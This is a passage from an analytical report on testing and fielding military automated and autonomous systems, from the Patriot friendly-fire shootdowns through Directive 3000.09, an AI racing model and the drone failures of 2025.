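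On 21 February the project office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming, but it did not say how long was too long. Officials later said they had thought more detail unnecessary because they presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds.

Army documents obtained by the Associated Press show that the problem worried the technicians little. The AP's report, published in the Seattle Times as *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), quoted the Patriot program office as saying it gave the change no significance "because no prior related tracking problems had been seen". That was a weak reason, since the Americans were not recording the data that would have shown such problems. The AP also reported that technicians sent no alerts to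 the field. This conflicts with GAO's account of the message of 21 February, although that message was too vague to be much of an alert.

The two accounts also give different arrival dates for the new software. According to the Army documents, it reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. GAO reported that it arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran from elsewhere in the country. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

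Army investigators considered the software error the most likely reason Alpha Battery failed to fire, but concluded that nobody would ever know for certain. GAO checked the code and also attributed the failure to the software error, with fewer qualifications. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to see whether long running times caused other problems.

### What waiting would have cost

The adaptation was rushed because Iraq was about to fire missiles at cities and military bases. Iraq went on to launch 81 Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. If the Army had finished its operational tests first, Israel would have had no defence against the Scuds. Sherman argues that Patriot saved many lives and helped to keep Israel from entering the war, which could have broken up the coalition against Iraq.

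Nobody has good figures for how many Scuds Patriot stopped, so the number of lives it saved is also uncertain. In December 1991 the Army claimed success against more than 80% of the Scuds that came within Patriot's coverage in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% in Israel. Hildreth found printed tracking data for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, and the data showed a Patriot detonating at its target in only one case. The Army relied heavily on reports written afterwards. Hildreth cited the Vincennes as a reason to distrust such reports, since the ship's tapes had contradicted its officers' memories.

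GAO was similarly doubtful. Its April 1992 testimony, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), credited the Army and its contractors with overcoming significant obstacles to field a defence, but found that the project manager's documents did not support his claim of 70% success. A GAO report that September, also called *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence that Patriot destroyed its target in about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence for another 16%. The Army did not collect the data needed to settle the question, so Patriot may have hit more than that.

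Sherman's argument about Israel depends less on the hit rate. Patriot could have reassured the Israeli public and government even if it missed most of the Scuds, as long as people believed it worked. His witnesses were managers from Raytheon and the Army project office, who had reason to think well of their own work. It is also hard to say what Israel would have done without Patriot. Even so, an unreliable defence was better than none, so the case for sending Patriot seems strong.

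The need for speed does not excuse what happened at Dhahran, where the Army could have had both speed and safety. Without withdrawing or delaying Patriot, it could have told crews to restart the computer every few hours, and it had the information to do so two weeks before the attack. Slowness was part of the problem, since the Army took twice as long to deliver the software correction as to write it.

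### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He thinks automatic mode suited Safeguard, which would have fired only in a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. The Army's original guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

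Scud missiles arrived too quickly for a person to control each step of the interception, so Patriot fired automatically in 1991. It sometimes launched at targets that did not exist, and Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army still came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, then cut crew training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers. After the shootdowns of 2003, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

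### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it began its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members were killed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The first error was that Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and so threatens the battery itself. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles that exist around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The computer applied the criteria correctly, but the inquiry said they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

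The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a transponder on a military aircraft answers a coded radio signal, should have caught the mistake. The battery sent the encrypted signal and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, with no indication in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought these limited communications might explain the missing code. A fuller picture of the surrounding airspace would also have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

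The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms, which encouraged automation bias. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. They followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the inquiry listed those rules among the contributory factors.

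The inquiry also criticised the route. The Tornado had flown at the published speed and height, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriots were.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but told them to keep their launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

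In April 2003 a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Because of that setting, the first launcher to become ready fired.

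The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

This was a failure of intent-outcome alignment in a system whose rules people had written and could read. The new precaution contributed to it, because with the launchers on standby, the order to make them ready had become an order to fire, and the director did not realise this. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, since the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also suspects that the launch crew were not certain they had hit an aircraft.

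### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war and called its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

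According to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), a critic of the Army's claims pointed out that Iraq had launched 23 missiles, and she called the claim of a perfect record a wild twisting of the facts. Her count is compatible with the board's, which included only missiles heading for places that Patriot had orders to protect.

Patriot made 11 engagements, including the two against friendly aircraft, which were 18% of the total. Hawley gives the same proportion but describes all 11 as ballistic-missile engagements. That is not quite right, because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

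The error rate looks tiny relative to the number of friendly flights. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a shootdown, which is more than any test programme could fly. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and that even very unlikely failures might therefore kill people.

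Testers could have flown an aircraft with a dead transponder towards a battery and watched what the crew did, rather than waiting for a rare accident. The board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share enough information, which left a battery "very much alone".

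The board's third criticism was that the Army operated Patriot with largely automatic procedures. These suited a heavy missile attack, in which operators would have no time to examine each target, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. Patriot was again working outside the conditions its users had prepared for, this time because of the mix of traffic rather than the running time.

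Haste was only part of the cause. The battery that shot down the Tornado had gone to war before its communications equipment arrived, but the Army had known about the IFF problem for years and had 11 years to act on Hawley's warning. Hawley partly blames the way the Pentagon develops weapons. Most serious evaluation comes just before a formal milestone, when the design is nearly finished and little time or money remains to change it.

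### Losing a defence that worked

The shootdowns also weakened the coalition's protection against missiles. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a controller can give that permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

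The United States had deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units, which until then had stopped every missile they were supposed to. Nobody died as a result of the restriction, but only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. In another attack, permission to fire might have arrived too late.

The Air Force's reaction is understandable, since it had just seen a safeguard fail and its own pilots were flying over the batteries. Soldiers on the ground were also at risk. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed a Patriot's radar after the Patriot mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board reported that the attackers had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. But the same commanders who had trusted the automatic mode too much now had a missile defence they could hardly use. Better evidence about when Patriot misidentified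 aircraft might have let them restrict it only in those situations, for example by creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the board recommended afterwards.

The board also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but Hawley is less confident that this would work. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds, and he argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He does not want to abandon automation either, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking every target. He would rather crews train on difficult cases until they learn when to trust or question the system.

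The Army added checks before firing, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training by much, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot launch.

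## Rules for testing autonomous weapons and early warnings about racing, 2012–2024

Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012, was the US Defense Department's first general policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It came nine years after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported the following week. The department replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the new version as the first major update.

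In June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive again (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

### What the tests have to show

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires verification, validation and realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The directive defines an unintended engagement as any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond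 the commander's intent. Passing verification alone would therefore not satisfy the directive.

These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon. They also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Changes made after the initial operational tests need further testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that require more testing. Such a rule would have been useful to the Army in 1991 and 2003, when it ran Patriot for longer periods and in busier airspace than planned.

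The directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee how minimum thresholds are set. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, since a faulty jammer usually does less harm than a faulty missile. But without a number, managers of a late programme can argue that 300 trials are enough when the risk calls for 3,000.

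### Who must approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

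At the first review, the officials mostly examine the design and the plans for testing it. At the second, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that its operators are adequately trained, that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and that lawyers have completed their review. Fielding means any operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype.

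The operational test office has no vote in the reviews, but it has a representative in the working group that supports them. It also approves the operational test plans for major programmes and others under its oversight. Two of the four voting officials are responsible for developing and buying weapons, which is similar to the arrangement Congress distrusted in 1983. However, the reviews do not replace the 1983 law, so the test office can still send Congress a damning report.

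Approval for one version of a weapon also covers later versions, unless the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters for neural networks because developers often retrain them.

Weapons that need no senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, devices that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. A Patriot battery firing automatically at ballistic missiles to protect a base appears to fit the last of these exemptions. That exemption makes sense because an operator may have only seconds to respond and armed forces had used such defences for decades. But a supervised defensive weapon can kill friendly pilots, as Patriot did. The testing requirements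 still apply to exempt weapons, although no senior official has to check that the tests were good enough.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver removes the senior review, but a separate part of the directive still requires testing. The directive states no time limit for the waiver. Such a waiver would have been reasonable in an emergency like the Iraqi Scud attacks of 1991.

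There is no public record of the senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether they ever stopped a dangerous weapon or delayed a useful one. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the process, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons. The services may have kept to weapons that were exempt from review, or they may have had reviews in secret.

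The 2023 revision made the process clearer but not much stricter. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and the new working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The gap around decision-support systems

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that cyber systems had their own policies and did not need to be in this one. An earlier edition, which GlobalSpec reproduces, does not list systems that are not weapons among its exclusions. Adding them probably only clarified the old rule, because the earlier directive was also about weapons.

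Decision-support systems fall outside the directive because they recommend targets and a person decides whether to attack. Oddly, the testing rules apply to a gun whose own computer suggests targets to its crew, because the gun is a semi-autonomous weapon, but not to a program at headquarters that suggests the same targets to an officer who passes them to the same crew. The department had been developing software like the headquarters program since it began Project Maven in 2017.

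Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that we should not presume these systems preserve human judgement. They imagine an analyst who chooses from a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. When the target prepares to move, the software proposes a new attack with a larger bomb and updates the estimate. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the decision. If all three rely on the same faulty estimate, their agreement adds little protection.

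The memo proposes extending Directive 3000.09 to these systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, operators would review every AI-generated target at every stage, and the software would keep records that investigators could read. Reviewing every target at every stage could use up much of the time that the software saves. The technical failures that worry Rosen and Anderson-Samways come from experiments, so it is uncertain how often they would occur in military use. But the Vincennes crew misread correct information under pressure, which is reason enough to test how people use such systems.

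In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes a narrower proposal, to apply the directive's testing standard to frontier models and approve each one only for particular uses. This seems easier to carry out because testers could focus on a defined job and commanders would not need to repeat a full review for every target.

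NSPM-11 partly fills the gap. It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification for all AI in national security, including decision support. But it does not itself create a senior review for decision-support systems like the one for autonomous weapons. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, covering both targeting recommendations and weapons. Gallego (2026) also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident that made the United States lose access to foreign bases.

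The distinction between software that advises and software that acts may not last long. In April 2026 the military approved a targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. If software could select a target and start an attack unless a person stopped it, the software and the weapon together would arguably be an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition.

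### Principles, tenets and manuals

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "responsible" principle requires people to use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI. The "equitable" principle requires the department to take steps to reduce unintended bias, and the "traceable" principle requires staff to understand how a system works and be able to audit it. A "reliable" system has well-defined uses and is tested for those uses throughout its life. A "governable" system lets people switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

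Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with these principles, so they bind weapons programmes while the 2023 text is in force. For other software, their authority comes from the Secretary of Defense's 2020 memorandum. The requirement for well-defined uses is awkward to apply to frontier models, which are attractive largely because staff can keep finding new uses for them.

In 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memorandum with six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, the trust of military users, the development and purchase of AI products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and staff training. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the tenets, said that they came from a memo, not a department instruction,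 and that the department had signalled that its staff should implement them. The tenets were still in place in October 2026, when GAO reported that programmes had followed them unevenly.

The operational test office's 2024 manual, which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems, has more force than the department's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing, which only offers advice. But the manual depends on testers to apply it, and the Pentagon cut the test office sharply a few months after the manual was issued.

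Other parts of the system are unsettled. In 2022 GAO recommended that the department define who is responsible for what in its AI work. Officials were still coordinating the document defining those responsibilities in August 2026 and expected to finish by April 2027, according to the status notes to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NSPM-11 then rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance.

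Britain's Ministry of Defence chose a broader rule. Its *JSP 936*, published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including software that only advises, which on paper avoids the gap in the American directive. The first part, which the ministry's staff must follow, requires an ethical risk assessment, assurance throughout a system's life, and a senior officer in each part of the ministry who is responsible for its use of AI. The scrutiny is meant to match the risk, so a scheduling tool gets much less than a targeting system. Like the American directive, *JSP 936* is internal policy, so a future government could relax it without passing a law.

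### Danzig's warning

All of these rules add time before fielding. The usual argument for shortening that time is that the United States is safer if it stays ahead of its rivals in technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, challenged this in *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), arguing that superiority is not the same as security.

He reasoned that AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex, new and hard to understand, and that they interact with one another. He inferred from experience with nuclear weapons and aviation that armed forces would sometimes lose control of them through accidents, sabotage or unexpected interactions. Military superiority may deter an enemy from attacking, but it doesn't prevent accidents.

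Danzig also expected rivals to copy whatever worked, some with lower safety standards or less money for testing. An American lead could therefore increase the number of dangerous systems worldwide, and an accident with a rival's pathogen or computer virus could harm Americans too. He had limited faith in keeping a person in the loop as a remedy. He wanted the United States to plan for accidents and work with other countries, including opponents, to reduce them.

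Danzig's argument shows that the need to stay ahead is not a sufficient reason by itself to skip a test. He did not try to show that the United States should give up its technological lead. He also admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks he described, so his argument cannot be used to determine how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety.

### A model of a race

A few years earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had modeled mathematically how competition can reduce safety. Their model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they said it could apply to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

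Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when µ is small.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

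In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both start with complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team reduces its safety to 0.9, it can beat a rival up to 0.1 more capable. Its chance of winning rises to 1 − 0.9²/2, or 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Each team therefore has a reason to reduce its safety.

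They stop when another small cut, ε, would cost as much as it gained. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives:

(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n

s = µ/(en)

In the example, s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that lowered its safety level to 0.4 would win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would be about 0.24, less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both had stayed completely safe, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5.

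The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for some other races:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

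Reducing enmity or making skill more important lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win.

Surprisingly, information about capabilities increases the danger in the model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, because it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is known, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain without falling behind. In the first row the average lead is a third, so the leader's safety averages a third and the chance of disaster is 67%. The model implies that good intelligence about a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous, especially if the two sides are close.

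These percentages follow from simple assumptions about how capability is distributed and how much a team gains by cutting safety. Nobody has measured either for military AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful because it shows that teams can end up in a dangerous race even if none of them is reckless.

### Scharre's objection to the "arms race" label

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for what armed forces are doing with AI. In a 2021 article in the Texas National Security Review, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he noted that scholars usually use the term only for rivals who increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. Military spending on AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the computer than to a battleship, so a country can't simply count its rival's AI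 and build more.

He still saw a danger in competition, mainly that armed forces would cut corners on testing because they believed they were in a race, whether or not they were. This is close to the mechanism in the racing model, which depends on what the teams believe about their rivals. His objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with the label, but the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described remains.

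### When the rivals are armies

Other differences between armies and the teams in the model matter more. An arms competition has no fixed end. Armies field many systems over decades, and one that falls behind at first can learn from its rival's mistakes. This should reduce the pressure to hurry, except when a war is under way or seems close.

The model also assumes that a disaster ruins everyone, whereas a faulty missile often kills the soldiers of the army that fired it or civilians nearby. This gives commanders a selfish reason to care about safety that the model leaves out. A false warning of nuclear attack would be closer to the model, because both sides could lose everything.

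The model also assumes that cutting safety always brings a team closer to winning. The Army skipped tests of the Sergeant York gun and still finished late with a weapon that didn't work, which suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold. A weapon has to be reliable to be useful in battle, so some testing makes an army stronger as well as safer. The assumption is more realistic for tests that protect people other than the user, such as checking that an air-defence system can recognise an airliner.

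The model may also understate the pressure on armies because Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, but a government may think that defeat in a major war would be worse than an accident with its own weapons. If the formula holds for an enmity of 2, two teams with µ = 1 would reduce their safety to 0.25 and face a 75% chance of disaster.

This affects whether one side should bind itself to a safety rule, a case Armstrong and colleagues do not work out. Suppose that one of the two teams with an enmity of 1 commits itself to complete safety and the other knows it. The second team's expected payoff is s × (1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82. At that level, it wins two-thirds of the races, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The committed team wins only a third of the races, but its AI always works, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

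With an enmity of 2, the same commitment still cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to about 38%, but the committed team's expected payoff falls from 0 to about −0.32. Much of the disagreement about unilateral restraint is therefore about how bad losing would be. People can reasonably reject restraint if they expect losing the race to mean losing a war, or accept it if they expect a setback that later work can repair.

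The calculation also assumes that the rival can see the commitment and believes it. Directive 3000.09 is public, but the department won't discuss its reviews of individual weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive those reviews in an emergency.

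## Why the United States chose speed, 2022 to January 2026

American troops often wait years for weapons they need. In June 2025 GAO found that the Defense Department expected 79 of its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first equipment. The average for a similar number of programmes was 10 years in 2019, before the department rewrote its acquisition policy to emphasise speed. Programme managers often attribute delays to problems found in testing. Faults take longer to correct when testers find them late, and troops go without the weapon in the meantime.

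Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The paper describes a Navy program in which years of testing neither met an urgent need nor produced an aircraft the Navy wanted to keep. In 2012, after an urgent request from commanders, the Navy gave Northrop Grumman $262 million to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned reconnaissance helicopter. It flew a year later, but the Pentagon spent six more years developing and assessing it before clearing it for operations in 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it.

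### What Ukraine gained from fast updates

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. After Russia's full-scale invasion, it cut that to as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. Ukrainian developers also changed systems already in use, including Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders. Kreps describes how Delta's developers sent out improvements within days, while units were using it in combat.

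The best-documented gain came from navigation software. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies added software that lets the drone navigate without satellite signals or keep flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One company supplies a guidance module for $300. If the drone itself costs $1,000, Ukraine would spend about $6,700 for each drone that reached its target at a 15% success rate, and about $1,700 with the module and a 75% success rate.

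Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. If 1,000 of them could carry the module, each month of delay in approving it would have meant about 18,000 fewer drones reaching their targets. Some of those would have destroyed nothing, since the strikes are still imprecise, but a careful testing programme would have had to prevent a great deal of harm to justify a year's delay.

Some of the equipment that reached the front worked badly. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that soldiers from Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, in 2024 after finding that it crashed and missed its targets. Another American drone, AeroVironment's Switchblade, underperformed because its limited early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Soldiers also coordinated through ordinary messaging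 apps. By September 2024 the Ukrainian government had banned one of them, Telegram, from state-issued devices because Russia could use it to track troops and adjust missile strikes.

Ukraine could tolerate failed drones because it could quickly abandon them. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. Most of the drones were cheap, a person still piloted each one, and a miss was usually obvious. In effect, Ukraine had moved much of its operational testing to the front, where ordinary soldiers used the drones in combat against a determined enemy.

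The United States could copy the two-week approvals more easily than the thousands of daily trials that made them tolerable, because in peacetime it has to learn about a drone's faults mainly from tests. Approving systems quickly and finding their faults in use also suits drones better than decision-support systems. A pilot can see that a drone has missed, but a staff officer may not learn that the software recommended the wrong building unless someone investigates the strike.

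### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 the Defense Department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other vehicles by August 2025. The plan drew on the war in Ukraine, but Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks wanted it to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), planners also hoped that an enemy would have to use expensive interceptors against inexpensive drones. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the schedule would force officials to decide sooner which AI was trustworthy enough to field.

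By the deadline the department had fielded hundreds of systems rather than thousands. T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme until earlier that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and suggested that there were "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), published by Inside Defense, gave a similar account. Soldiers can't use a drone that is still on contract, so the department seems to have missed its target by a wide margin. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper also quoted the programme's supporters as saying that its more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology.

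Testing was probably not the main cause of the shortfall. In interviews with Steckler, two officials who had worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. American factories also had too little capacity. Fixing these problems would have delivered more drones by August 2025 than skipping tests would have.

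The Pentagon can field a weapon quickly, as it did with LUCAS, an attack drone based on Iran's Shahed. In the summer of 2025 it gave SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, a $30 million contract for the drone. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

### The test failures of 2025

Several of the new systems failed publicly in 2025. In May, the Navy was launching 30 drone boats in an exercise off California when boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) broke the story. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post retelling it, implies that all 30 boats stopped, while TechCrunch reports that more than a dozen did. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible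 loss of life, but the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Stopping is reasonable for a boat that can't interpret its instructions, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires something similar. But boats adrift at night endanger other ships, and these stopped together. If one software fault disabled a dozen boats, the Navy had seen only one failure.

Other companies besides Anduril had problems. Reuters reported that in a Navy test that July, involving boats from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. It is unclear how much Replicator's deadline contributed to these problems. The Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* quotes an unidentified account of another Navy boat test, in which pressure was building with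 less than two months to go. This suggests that the deadline may have contributed, but new boats also fail in unhurried tests.

In August, Anduril's Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, caused a 22-acre fire during a test in Oregon. A mechanical fault had also damaged the engine of Fury, the company's unmanned fighter jet, during a ground test that summer. In November two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

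Anduril replied in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot", and called such failures an essential part of development. Its spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, chief executive Brian Schimpf compared the criticism to the resistance SpaceX had met from established contractors.

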